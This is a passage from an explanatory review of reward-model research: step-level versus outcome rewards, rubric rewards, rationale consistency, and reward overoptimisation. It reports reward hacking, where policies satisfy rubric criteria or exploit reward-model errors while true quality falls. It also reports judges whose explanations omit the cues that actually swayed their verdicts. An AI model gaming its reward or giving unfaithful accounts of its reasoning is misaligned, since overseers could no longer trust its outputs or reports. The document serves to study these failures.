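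Those two training sets weren't comparable, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model supplied the labels instead of human annotators. They trained small reward models on identical solutions with different labels. Labels for each step worked best, followed by labels that recorded only whether the solution contained a mistake, and then labels based on the final answer. The second kind avoids rewarding bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, but only step labels also locate the mistake, so both properties seem to help.

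The advantage carried over to recent exams that the models could not have seen in training. Each method chose among 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | Process reward model | Outcome reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics contests) | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
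| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

On all three AP exams, which American students take for university credit, the outcome reward model did worse than a simple vote. The same model wrote the solutions for training and testing, so the exams test a shift in prompts, not in response style.

The amount of step supervision probably explains most of the disagreement between the two studies. Uesato and colleagues had 9,856 step labels, about 80 times fewer than Lightman and colleagues, whose own results suggest that a few step labels do about as well as many outcome labels. Uesato and colleagues also started their process reward model from the trained outcome reward model, which would have made the two models more alike. Lightman and colleagues also used harder problems and a stronger language model. However, they graded only final answers, so their results don't show how often the chosen solutions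 contained bad reasoning.

### How step labels have changed

Developers have since applied step-level reward models beyond mathematics, for example to database queries, software repair and medicine, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025). To rely less on human annotators, they now often generate the labels automatically or with formal verification software, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes. It is often unclear whether a single action by an agent was correct, so researchers estimate the action's value from the eventual outcome.

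This can change what a step label means. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of step t as

q_t = P(final answer is correct | problem, steps 1 to t).

Developers can estimate the chance that a step leads to the right answer by having a language model finish the solution from that step several times. If six of eight attempts reach the right answer, the estimate is 0.75. The claim that there are two days in a day could score highly because the solution still ends correctly, but a person would mark the step wrong. A reward model trained on these estimates learns to predict whether an unfinished solution will end correctly, which may not match people's judgements of the steps.

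Uesato and colleagues found that outcome labels teach a model to judge steps, but more recent evidence is mixed. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same result for a model that writes out its reasoning before predicting whether a solution is correct. In two case studies in *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), an outcome reward model's scores fluctuated and bore little relation to which steps were right.

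Step-level models also have trouble with unfamiliar problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that they typically fail on problems harder than those in the two datasets above, and do worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested five step-level models on 4,687 chains of reasoning, changing the structure of the reasoning but not the final answer. The models had clearly different weaknesses, so a result for one may not hold for another. In deductive logic, *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that many kinds of step reward were tried on three sizes of model, and none of the rewards helped the policy learn. A reward that suited one type of problem often did not suit another.

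### Scoring a solution without the question

If a reward model judges whether a solution answers the question, removing the question should make it much worse at choosing solutions. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tried this with four reward models for mathematics and, in another test, paired solutions with the wrong questions. The table shows the average share of problems solved on four datasets when the reward model chose among 16 solutions (Skywork) or eight (Llama).

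| Reward model | No reward model | Full input | Question removed | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, step-level | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork 7B, step-level | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama 8B, outcome | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 8B, step-level | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that understanding the question matters little. Removing the question reduced the Skywork models' gains by less than half a point, but those gains were only two or three points to begin with. The Llama models' gains were larger, at 10.4 and 8.2 points, and fell by 3.0 and 1.9 points without the question, or roughly a quarter.

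Removing the question also removes less information than it seems to, because a solution usually repeats the question's numbers and names what it is calculating. In the wrong-question test, selecting solutions with the Llama models worked no better than using no reward model, which shows that these models did check solutions against the question when it was included.

The results show that a reward model can rank solutions fairly well from the solutions alone. Such a model might not notice when a coherent solution answers a misread question, such as one to the face-mask problem that correctly finds six masks a day and stops there. A direct test would score this solution and the full one under two versions of the question, one about a single day and one about two days, much as Shen and colleagues did with RAM and ROM. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) gives some reason for concern, because two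 step-level models were reliably unaffected by changes in style but each missed certain errors in logic, and one failed to penalise solutions to the wrong question.

### Training on reasons that a model wrote

A step label shows where a mistake is, while a written rationale can also explain what is wrong. In *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) added rationales to preference data and trained policies on both. A language model, not the annotators, wrote the rationales after being told which response had won, so they may give neither the annotator's reason nor the feature that caused the choice.

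The method extends DPO, in which the policy is also an implicit reward model. For each pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − γ × log π(rationale | prompt, responses, preference),

where r is the implicit score and γ sets the weight of the rationale. The second term trains the policy to produce the explanation when it is given the winner. Nothing in the loss requires the score to depend on the explanation, as ReCouPLe's projection does for robots. The rationale can affect the policy's answers only because both come from the same network.

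The main experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct, with GPT-4o as the judge. On the Orca dataset, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 preference pairs to beat the starting model 60% of the time, while the version with rationales needed 3,000 and eventually passed 66%. The model trained with rationales also wrote much shorter answers, with an average length of 364 against 2,021 for ordinary DPO. The chosen responses in Orca were shorter on average than the rejected ones, so ordinary DPO's long answers did not simply reflect labels that favoured length. Accuracy on a set of trivia questions was 35.7% with rationales and 34.9% without.

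To test whether the content of the rationales mattered, Just and colleagues trained two more policies on altered rationales and compared each with the policy trained on the originals. The policy trained on rationales shuffled between pairs, which made them irrelevant, won less than 1% of comparisons and lost 99%. The policy trained on rationales with their meaning reversed won 10% and lost 87%. The benefit therefore can't come merely from training on extra text.

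These comparisons don't establish that the policy learned the reasons, though. Models trained on shuffled or reversed rationales were compared with models trained on the original rationales, not with ordinary DPO, so the results can't separate the benefit of good rationales from the harm of bad ones. Shuffled rationales also did more damage than reversed ones, and one would expect the opposite if only true reasons mattered. A reversed rationale still discusses the right prompt and responses, while a shuffled one teaches the model to write off-topic text. The two tests are also hard to compare because shuffling started from detailed rationales and reversal from general ones.

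The paper's theory has a similar gap. It measures how much a rationale reveals about which response won, beyond what the prompt and responses reveal. By that measure, a rationale consisting only of "the first response is better" would be perfectly informative, although it would give no reason and merely repeat the label. More recent work, such as Wang and colleagues', rewards a judge when its reasons match people's reasons.

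### Rubrics as rewards

Rubrics put the reasons into the calculation of the reward. A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular prompt, such as "states the correct dose" or "mentions side effects", and a language model judges which ones a response meets. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the standard reward is

R = Σ w_i s_i / Σ (positive w_i), limited to between 0 and 1,

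where s_i is 1 if the response meets criterion i and 0 otherwise. Criteria for things to avoid have negative weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that checking an answer against a known solution is the special case with one criterion. Even where such a check exists, a rubric can add to it, for example by penalising bad steps that lead to a right answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey, cites work in which combining the two kinds of reward beat either alone.

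When scores for separate criteria are added up, a response can make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for the correct dose and 1 point for each of five minor criteria. A response with the wrong dose that meets all the minor criteria scores 5/10, the same as a response that gets only the dose right. A doctor might consider the first response worthless. One remedy is to group criteria and give credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it.

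The quality of a rubric depends heavily on who writes it. In *RubricBench* (2026), people chose the better of two responses 92.0% of the time when they followed human-written rubrics, and 61.0% of the time when they followed rubrics written by Google's Gemini. With the same change of rubrics, Gemini's own accuracy as a judge fell from 83.0% to 54.0%, little better than guessing. The judges were the same, so the rubrics caused the drop. In one example, the generated rubric ranked literal instruction-following above safety, which led to a preference for a response that broke the safety policy. However, the human-written rubrics are part of the benchmark, so they may match the standards behind its labels more closely than another person's rubrics would.

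In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), rubrics from an automated method did significantly better than human-written ones for research questions, and also better than rubrics that a language model wrote from its own knowledge. More criteria don't necessarily mean closer agreement with experts about what matters. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that experts used 7.4 criteria on average in one dataset, while its own method produced 25.0. Its test on RubricBench kept only comparisons in which the two rubric scores differed by more than 0.10, about half of them (1,760 of 3,441), and accuracy on the rest could be much lower.

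Developers can also learn the criteria from preferences. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) evaluates its rubrics partly by label accuracy, which may not reveal a spurious criterion such as length. But a reader can find such a criterion in the rubric and remove it, which is much harder with a scalar reward model.

Rubric rewards don't cover qualities the rubric omits. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a policy before and after training on rubric rewards. The trained policy won when strong language models judged by the rubric, but lost when similar models judged overall quality without it. It met more of the listed criteria but got worse at things the rubrics left out, such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness. Using a stronger model to check the criteria reduced the problem but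 did not remove it, because even a perfect check covers only the listed criteria.

Several methods from 2026 try to limit this damage. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the policy can't tailor its answers to a fixed list, but this can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training starts. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the policy's errors, while keeping to the original rubric's intended requirements. These repairs depend on someone or something noticing the omission. *Rubric Dropout* checks for problems by having a stronger model from another family grade the same answers, and acknowledges that this model isn't always right. If both graders use the same incomplete rubric, neither will penalise a fault the rubric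 omits.

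## Comparing a reward model's stated reasons with those of annotators

The rationales that Just and colleagues trained on came from a language model, so their results don't show whether a model gives the same reasons as people. Wang and colleagues used reasons that annotators had written. They measured what they call rationale consistency, the share of these reasons that a generative reward model, or another language model acting as a judge, also gave.

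### Counting the reasons a model recovers

The annotators' reasons come from HelpSteer3, which *HelpSteer3-Preference* describes as a dataset of more than 40,000 human-annotated samples, including science, coding and multilingual tasks. Wang and colleagues took 250 pairs from each of four areas and had GPT-5 turn the annotators' comments on each pair into one list of separate points. GPT-5 kept specific criticisms, merged duplicates, and dropped vague remarks and points on which the annotators contradicted each other. The lists have three to seven points, with an average of 4.37. The researchers read 93 of the lists and found that they reflected the comments faithfully.

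The model under test lists five reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. Another language model, the matcher, compares the two lists. It gives each human reason a score from 0 to 1 for how fully one of the model's reasons expresses it, and a vague statement such as "B has a better plot" scores 0. Each of the model's reasons can count towards only one human reason, which stops a single broad statement from earning credit several times. For one pair, the result is

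recall = sum of the matched scores / number of human reasons.

Four human reasons with scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 give a recall of 0.375. Rationale consistency is the average recall over all pairs.

In the advertisement example, a user wanted advertisements for something called Tips, with a limit of 100. The human list has four points:

- The losing response never names Tips.
- It uses hashtags, which don't suit advertisements.
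- It breaks the limit of 100 characters if the hashtags count.
- The winning response leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 recovered three of the four points, missing only the one about hashtags, so its recall was 75%. It wrote that at least two of the advertisements were 110 to 120 characters long, which is correct (two have 119 and 120). o3-mini chose the same response, but its recall was 0.

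The annotators' fourth point counts against the response they preferred, so it can't be a reason for their choice. The lists contain the faults that annotators noticed in either response. A model that gave every point in favour of the preferred response, and no others, would score only 75% on this pair.

### What nineteen models recovered

Wang and colleagues tested 19 recent models, and the best had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. o3-mini's score was almost 50% lower than o3's, although the two had similar label accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash matched Gemini 3 Pro on label accuracy but scored well below it on rationale consistency.

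The researchers conclude that label accuracy no longer separates the strongest models, while rationale consistency does. Sampling error is part of the problem with label accuracy. Most models scored between about 76% and 82%, and an accuracy of 80% on 1,000 pairs has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, so many of the differences between models are too small to interpret.

Wang and colleagues call the o3-mini pattern "deceptive alignment". That term normally describes a model that behaves well during training for strategic reasons while having other goals. These experiments did not test for strategy or intent. The models gave the right answer with the wrong reasons, which other researchers call spurious correctness.

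The ranking of models hardly depended on which model did the matching. Qwen3 Plus and DeepSeek-R1 gave almost identical scores (R² = 0.983), with a typical difference of 0.006. But two language models can make the same mistakes, and the paper doesn't compare either one's matches with human matches. One of its examples, about a Python tool, suggests that the matching can be lenient. The annotators had complained that a suggested command would disable all imports instead of one kind. The paper treats this complaint as matched by a remark that the response didn't mention adjusting imports by hand.

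A second check used creative writing and different annotators. Three people assessed each of 350 pairs, and the researchers kept the 207 on which they agreed. The rankings of nine models on the two datasets had a correlation of 0.85, in large part because the five weakest models kept nearly the same order. Among the top four, GPT-5 fell from first place to third (0.359 to 0.279) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from third to first (0.288 to 0.332). The measure therefore separates strong judges from weak ones more reliably than it ranks the strong ones.

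### Training on labels alone, or on labels and reasons

Wang and colleagues then trained generative reward models, starting from two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. One version received a reward of 1 for a verdict that agreed with the label and 0 otherwise. The other received

reward = rationale reward × label reward,

so it earned nothing for good reasons with a wrong verdict, or for a right verdict with no matching reasons.

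The rationale reward is average precision, which depends on the order of the model's reasons as well as how many match human ones. For each model reason that matches a human one, the reward calculates the share of matches among the model's reasons up to and including that one. It then adds up these shares and divides by the number of human reasons. Suppose there are four human reasons and the model recovers three. If the model lists them first, second and third, the reward is (1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. If it lists them third, fourth and fifth, after two reasons that don't match, the reward is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4 = 0.36. Recall is 75% in both cases.

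During training, the reward model generated eight assessments of each pair. Those with above-average rewards became more probable, and the others less so. When all eight verdicts are right, the label-only version gives every assessment the same reward, so it learns nothing from the pair, however good or bad the reasons are. The combined reward is still higher for the assessment whose reasons best match the annotators'.

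| Measure | Before training | Labels only | Labels and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons recovered, HelpSteer3 | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| Human reasons recovered, creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| Model reasons that cite specific evidence | 93.6% | 45.4% | 98.7% |
| Model reasons that only praise one response | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |
| Model reasons only about style | 3.8% | 26.2% | 3.0% |
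| Model reasons that nobody could check | 2.3% | 21.2% | about 0.2% or less |

The two versions learned to predict the labels equally well during training, but their reasons diverged. The version trained only on labels stopped checking details and wrote things like "the code has a logical error" without locating the error. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which is the same for a given verdict whether or not the model checked the details.

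Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, found a similar decline using their own reconstruction of the human reasons in HelpSteer3. Label-only training raised accuracy from 74.5% to 75.1%, while recall of the human reasons fell from 68.3% to 54.1%. Their starting recall is far above the 25% that Wang and colleagues measured on data from the same source, so the absolute figure depends heavily on how researchers build and match the lists of reasons.

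The evidence that better reasons carry over to new material is weaker. In creative writing, the combined reward raised recall by only 0.014 over the untrained model, which could be chance with 207 pairs, while label-only training lowered it by 0.071. The gain may be small because the HelpSteer3 lists contain only faults, so a model trained on them learns to leave out strengths, which the creative-writing lists include.

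The larger gain on HelpSteer3 may also be inflated. The researchers converted all of that dataset's explanations into training lists, and they report using HelpSteer3-Atomic, the set with the 1,000 test pairs, for both training and evaluation. They don't make clear whether they kept the test pairs out of training.

### Label accuracy on other benchmarks

The combined reward also improved label accuracy on two benchmarks outside the training data. RM-Bench includes pairs in which style is misleading, and JudgeBench tests whether a judge can pick the verifiably correct response.

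| Starting model | Training reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Labels only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Labels and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Labels only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Labels and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

The two versions agreed with the training labels equally often and differed only in how well they generalised to new data. This would happen if the lower-scoring version had learned shortcuts from the labels. The gains were 2 to 3 points on RM-Bench and 6 to 9 points on JudgeBench. The paper reports that both JudgeBench gains were above 7%, but the larger model's was 6.3 points.

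However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human reasons, because the combined reward also gives the model more information per pair by distinguishing between assessments with the same verdict. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have trained a third version on lists written by a language model, or on human lists shuffled between pairs. Such a control matters because in the off-road driving study by Nayak and colleagues, a penalty for unsteady scores helped the policies at least as much as people's reasons did.

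Chen and colleagues' own method relies on reasons from a language model. Their reward model lists the differences between two responses, marks each as material or immaterial, turns the material ones into criteria, and then judges the responses by those criteria. Its reward is also calculated by multiplying a score for a correct verdict by a score for matching a reference list. The number of claims that count is limited to the number of items in the reference list, so a model gains nothing by making ten claims when the list has three items.

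A large Qwen model wrote the reference lists, and the researchers kept those that led to the same verdict as the human label. To discourage the model from inventing criteria to suit a response it favoured, they hid the responses while it wrote the criteria and gave it only the differences between them. Agreement with these lists does not establish agreement with the annotators' reasons, because the filter checks only the verdict and the accuracy of quotations. The researchers' 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 76.1% on RM-Bench. They say it surpasses all open-source reward models, but their comparison omits Wang and colleagues' models, which were larger and scored over 10 points higher on that benchmark.

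### Valid reasons that annotators didn't list

A model with low rationale consistency may still give good reasons. Before training, 93.6% of the Qwen model's reasons cited specific evidence, but it recovered only a quarter of the human reasons. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the model giving different reasons from the annotators, rather than vague ones.

One of the paper's examples compares two lists of moves for a video-game character. The label-only model's criticisms were that the losing response wrote "novelists" for "movelist" and misspelled the character's name. Both are true, and a reasonable person could prefer the other response because of them. The model scored zero because the annotators had instead listed a wrong name for the setting, inconsistent formatting and a missing section.

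The model had also praised the winning response for including all the sections, among them the one that the losing response lacked, but it got no credit for this. In another example, about a rumour that Margaret Thatcher hypnotised her ministers, GPT-5 praised the winning response for refuting the rumour and got full credit for matching the annotators' complaint that the losing response had not refuted it. If the matcher sometimes rejects a point because the model phrases it as praise, part of the fall in recall after label-only training comes from the switch to one-sided praise, and the model may still be detecting the same differences.

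Limiting models to five reasons lowers the maximum score only when the annotators gave more than five. A model can recover at most 83% of six human reasons, or 71% of seven. The average human list has fewer than five reasons, so the limit can't explain why the best models reach only 0.4. It does leave models little room to mention valid reasons that the annotators skipped.

More importantly, Wang and colleagues don't report how many of one annotator's reasons another annotator would recover, so readers can't tell how far a score of 0.4 is below human performance. They could have calculated this, because HelpSteer3 has comments from several annotators on the same pair. In the Thatcher example, the merged list has three points: an unsupported claim, a failure to refute the rumour, and an irrelevant discussion of metaphor. The third annotator's comment, as the paper prints it, mentions only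 the unsupported claim. That annotator would score 33% on the paper's measure, which is less than GPT-5's average. One example can't establish the level of human performance, but it shows that a single annotator may find it hard to match a list merged from several.

The human reasons can also be wrong. For the Python question, the list includes contradictory claims that a command-line option doesn't exist and that it disables too much. People's explanations may also not be the real reasons for their choices, as the experiment with identical stockings showed. Rationale consistency therefore measures agreement with what annotators wrote. It is better evidence when used to compare models or training methods on the same lists than as a single score, such as 0.4, taken on its own.

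In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human reasons in a form that avoids some of these difficulties. Annotators compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages and wrote a separate reason for each of five judgements: relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. In about 10% of pairs, an annotator preferred one response on one specific criterion and the other response on another, which a single overall label would conceal. Among the twelve language models tested as judges, the highest coverage of the human reasons was 39.3 out of 100. The similarity to 0.4 may be a coincidence, because this study automatically measured whether one text supports another instead of matching lists.

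### Whether the written reasons produced the verdict

Even perfect recall would not show that a model reached its verdict through the reasons it wrote. When Wang and colleagues tested other reward formulas, a model trained only to match human reasons gave a verdict that contradicted its own reasons in 7.8% of cases. It might list the faults of one response and then choose that response.

They also tried adding the two rewards, with a weight of 0.8 on reasons and 0.2 on the label. If a model's reasons score 0.6, the sum is 0.48 for a wrong verdict and 0.68 for a right one, so good reasons and a right verdict each raise the reward separately. The product is 0 for a wrong verdict and 0.6 for a right one.

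The model trained on the sum contradicted itself in 16.5% of cases, compared with 0.9% for the model trained on the product. In those cases, its verdict can't have followed from its written reasons. Yet its average accuracy on the two benchmarks was slightly higher, at 85.5% against 84.6%, so a developer who selected reward models by label accuracy would have picked it.

A model can more easily give reasons that support its verdict than reach the correct verdict. When the judges in PRIMEAPE disagreed with the annotators, their reasons still supported their own verdicts 65.8% of the time. Asking for reasons also didn't consistently bring verdicts closer to people's. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that incorrect labels almost always came with critiques that didn't match the human ones.

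More direct tests change something that should not affect the judgement and check whether the explanation mentions it. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached labels to responses, such as "new (2025)" and "old (1950)", or named a person or a language model as the source, then swapped the labels without changing the text. Judges consistently favoured responses marked as new, and preferred responses attributed to a person over those attributed to a language model. Their explanations never mentioned the labels, and cited clarity, fluency or completeness instead.

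*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses the same two measures. The verdict shift rate is the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, and the cue acknowledgment rate is how often the explanation mentions the label. If 30 of 100 verdicts change and no explanation mentions the label, the explanations omit something that affected the verdicts. The first measure needs a baseline, because a judge may give different verdicts on the same input. If 10 of 100 verdicts change when the input is repeated, the labels account for about 20 of the 30. However, random changes would not produce a consistent preference for responses marked as new.

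These experiments show that an explanation can be incomplete, but the stated reasons may still have influenced the judgement. A judge could respond to both clarity and the date but mention only clarity. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites studies that found similar omissions outside judging, where language models used hidden hints to reach an answer but often left the hints out of their written reasoning.

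Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how models that reason in writing before acting decide whether to call an external tool. A simple classifier could read the decision from the model's internal activations with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the other decision, behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The model then often justified the new decision in its written reasoning instead of resisting it. A reward model might also decide first and then list reasons, but the study did not test judgements of responses, so this can't be assumed.

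Wang and colleagues' models write their reasons before the verdict, so the reasons could influence it. The paper doesn't test this by altering the reasons and checking whether the verdict changes to match. The 0.9% contradiction rate shows that the reasons and the verdict nearly always agree, but they would also agree if the model had picked a response first and then generated reasons to fit.

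## What happens when a policy is trained against the reward model

A reward model overrates some outputs and underrates others. Training a policy to score highly favours the overrated outputs, so the training itself causes a distribution shift towards them.

### Low average error with high regret

Suppose a language model gives an ordinary answer to some prompt 999 times in 1,000, and a useless answer once. The true reward is 1 for the ordinary answer and 0 for the useless one. The reward model correctly scores the ordinary answer 1, but scores the useless one 2.

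The reward model's average error over the language model's answers is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. If developers sample pairs of answers at random, only about 0.2% of pairs contain one of each kind. A reward model that ranks all of those pairs wrongly and every other pair correctly has a label accuracy of 99.8%.

A policy that maximises the learned score gives the rare answer every time. Its regret, the true reward of the best policy minus its own, is 1 − 0 = 1, the worst possible. If the rare answer were ten times rarer, the average error would fall to 0.0002, but the regret would still be 1. However low the average error is, regret can still be high if a bad output is rare enough.

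If every score is within ε of the true reward, regret is at most 2ε, because the reward model can score the policy's chosen output at most ε too high and the best output at most ε too low. A low average error protects much less against large regret. If the average error is δ, the score of an output with probability p can be off by as much as δ/p, which in this example is 0.002/0.001 = 2.

The harm from this error depends on how hard developers optimise against the reward model. In best-of-N sampling, the rare answer is chosen whenever it appears among the samples, which happens 1.6% of the time with 16 samples and 63% of the time with 1,000. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/β) and rescales. This policy gives the rare answer 0.3% of the time at β = 1, 13% at β = 0.2 and 96% at β = 0.1. As the penalty weakens, the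 policy changes little at first and then abruptly.

Another protection is pessimism, which means lowering the scores of outputs that the data provide little information about. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a proof that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds, provided the data cover enough. In the example, subtracting more than 1 from the rare answer's score would be enough. But someone has to estimate how much to subtract, and the robot policies that Tien and colleagues trained exploited the errors in such an estimate.

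### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to rate outputs throughout training would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of them. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score was still rising.

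Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, and let R be the gain in gold score. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

Here α sets how much the policy gains at first, and β sets how quickly further optimisation erodes that gain. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. This β is not the strength of the KL penalty.

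The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, where R = 1.25. The divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so this peak corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 responses. Choosing among 60,000 raises d to 3.16 and lowers R to 1.16.

For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 0.8 and β = 0.3, the peak is a gain of 1.6 at d = 5.3, and the gain falls to about 1.0 at twice that distance. The formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

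Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, but the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies degraded more slowly, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, because it did not change the gold score at a given KL distance, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

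Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with variances of 4 for the gold score and 1 for the noise. A response that scores 5 points above average on the proxy will score, on average, 5 × 4/(4 + 1) = 4 points above average on the gold measure. The proxy overstates the improvement, but a higher proxy score still means a higher gold score on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to outputs outside the training distribution. Their example is a reward model that learns that longer answers are better, which is true in the training data but not for very long answers. They did not test this explanation separately, and noise with a different distribution could also produce a fall.

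The gold model is also an imperfect stand-in for people. It has the same architecture as the proxies, so they may share errors that the experiment can't detect. The experiment also omits the difference between what annotators choose and what they want.

### Whether more comparisons solve the problem

Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models to measure how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, used each to choose among up to 8,192 responses, and recorded the highest gold score its choices reached.

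They also proved a limit for a simplified model of the problem:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold rewards, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given response is a possible answer to a given prompt. With M = 100,000 and p = 0.01, the logarithm is 7.6, so a divergence above 7.6 does not raise the limit, which is 3.9σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise the logarithm to 9.9 and the limit to 4.45σ, an increase of only 14%.

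The measured peaks closely followed the square root of log M, and the trend persisted when noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, however, log M itself fitted almost as well (R² = 0.990, compared with 0.992 for its square root). The results rule out gains proportional to M or √M, so more data of the same kind brings steadily smaller improvements.

The good fit doesn't show that the simplified model is right about the cause. The simplified model treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so comparing two responses provides no information about a third. A real reward model is useful only because it generalises from the features of responses it has seen, and the one in the experiment had to judge responses to new prompts. The experiment also only selected or reweighted responses from the original language model, without training a policy.

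### Two judges with the same accuracy

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimisation about equally well. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two generative reward models with nearly the same label accuracy that led to very different policies. The paper connects the difference to the reasons the reward models wrote.

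They call a verdict spuriously correct if it agrees with the label but its written reasons don't match a reference. In their illustration, a user has frozen during a presentation, and the reward model correctly prefers the more sympathetic reply, but because it has bullet points. The rate of spurious correctness is

correct verdicts with reasons that don't match / all correct verdicts.

This measure gives each pair a single yes-or-no score, whereas Wang and colleagues' rationale consistency gives partial credit for each human reason recovered. A language model, the matcher, identifies the decisive points in the reference and checks whether the reward model's text explicitly mentions them.

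| Dataset | Label accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Label accuracy, RRM-32B | Spuriously correct, Qwen3-14B | Spuriously correct, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The researchers then used each reward model to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward model compared every new answer with a fixed answer from another language model, and the policy received +1 if its answer won and −1 if it lost. To stop the policy from writing ever longer answers, an answer also received −1 if it was more than 40% to 60% longer than the fixed one, with the exact limit depending on length.

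The reward rose steadily under both reward models. On eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, code, instruction-following and conversation, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The policy averaged 53.9 before this training and 59.1 after training with Qwen3-14B. The paper shows RRM-32B's result only in graphs, but the correlations it reports imply a final average of about 54.8.

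### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

To reduce spurious correctness, Lai and colleagues trained reward models with a stricter reward of 1 if the verdict is right and the reasons match the reference, and 0 otherwise. They trained a comparison version on the same preference pairs and with the same settings, but gave it 1 for any right verdict. They then used each version to train a policy. The first three columns of figures in the table are for HelpSteer3.

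| Reward model | Label accuracy | Spuriously correct | Right verdict and matching reasons | Policy's average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 72.9% | 45.8% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, labels only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, labels and reasons | 73.1% | 34.6% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
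| Qwen3-14B, labels only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, labels and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

Training on reasons reduced spurious correctness on all three datasets. Compared with training on labels only, it also improved the policies, by 2.1 points with the smaller reward model and 2.3 with the larger. With the smaller reward model, the policy scored higher on questions from a 2025 mathematics contest (64.2 against 58.3) but lower on a test of instruction-following (26.9 against 30.3). The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, and people did not judge the policies' answers.

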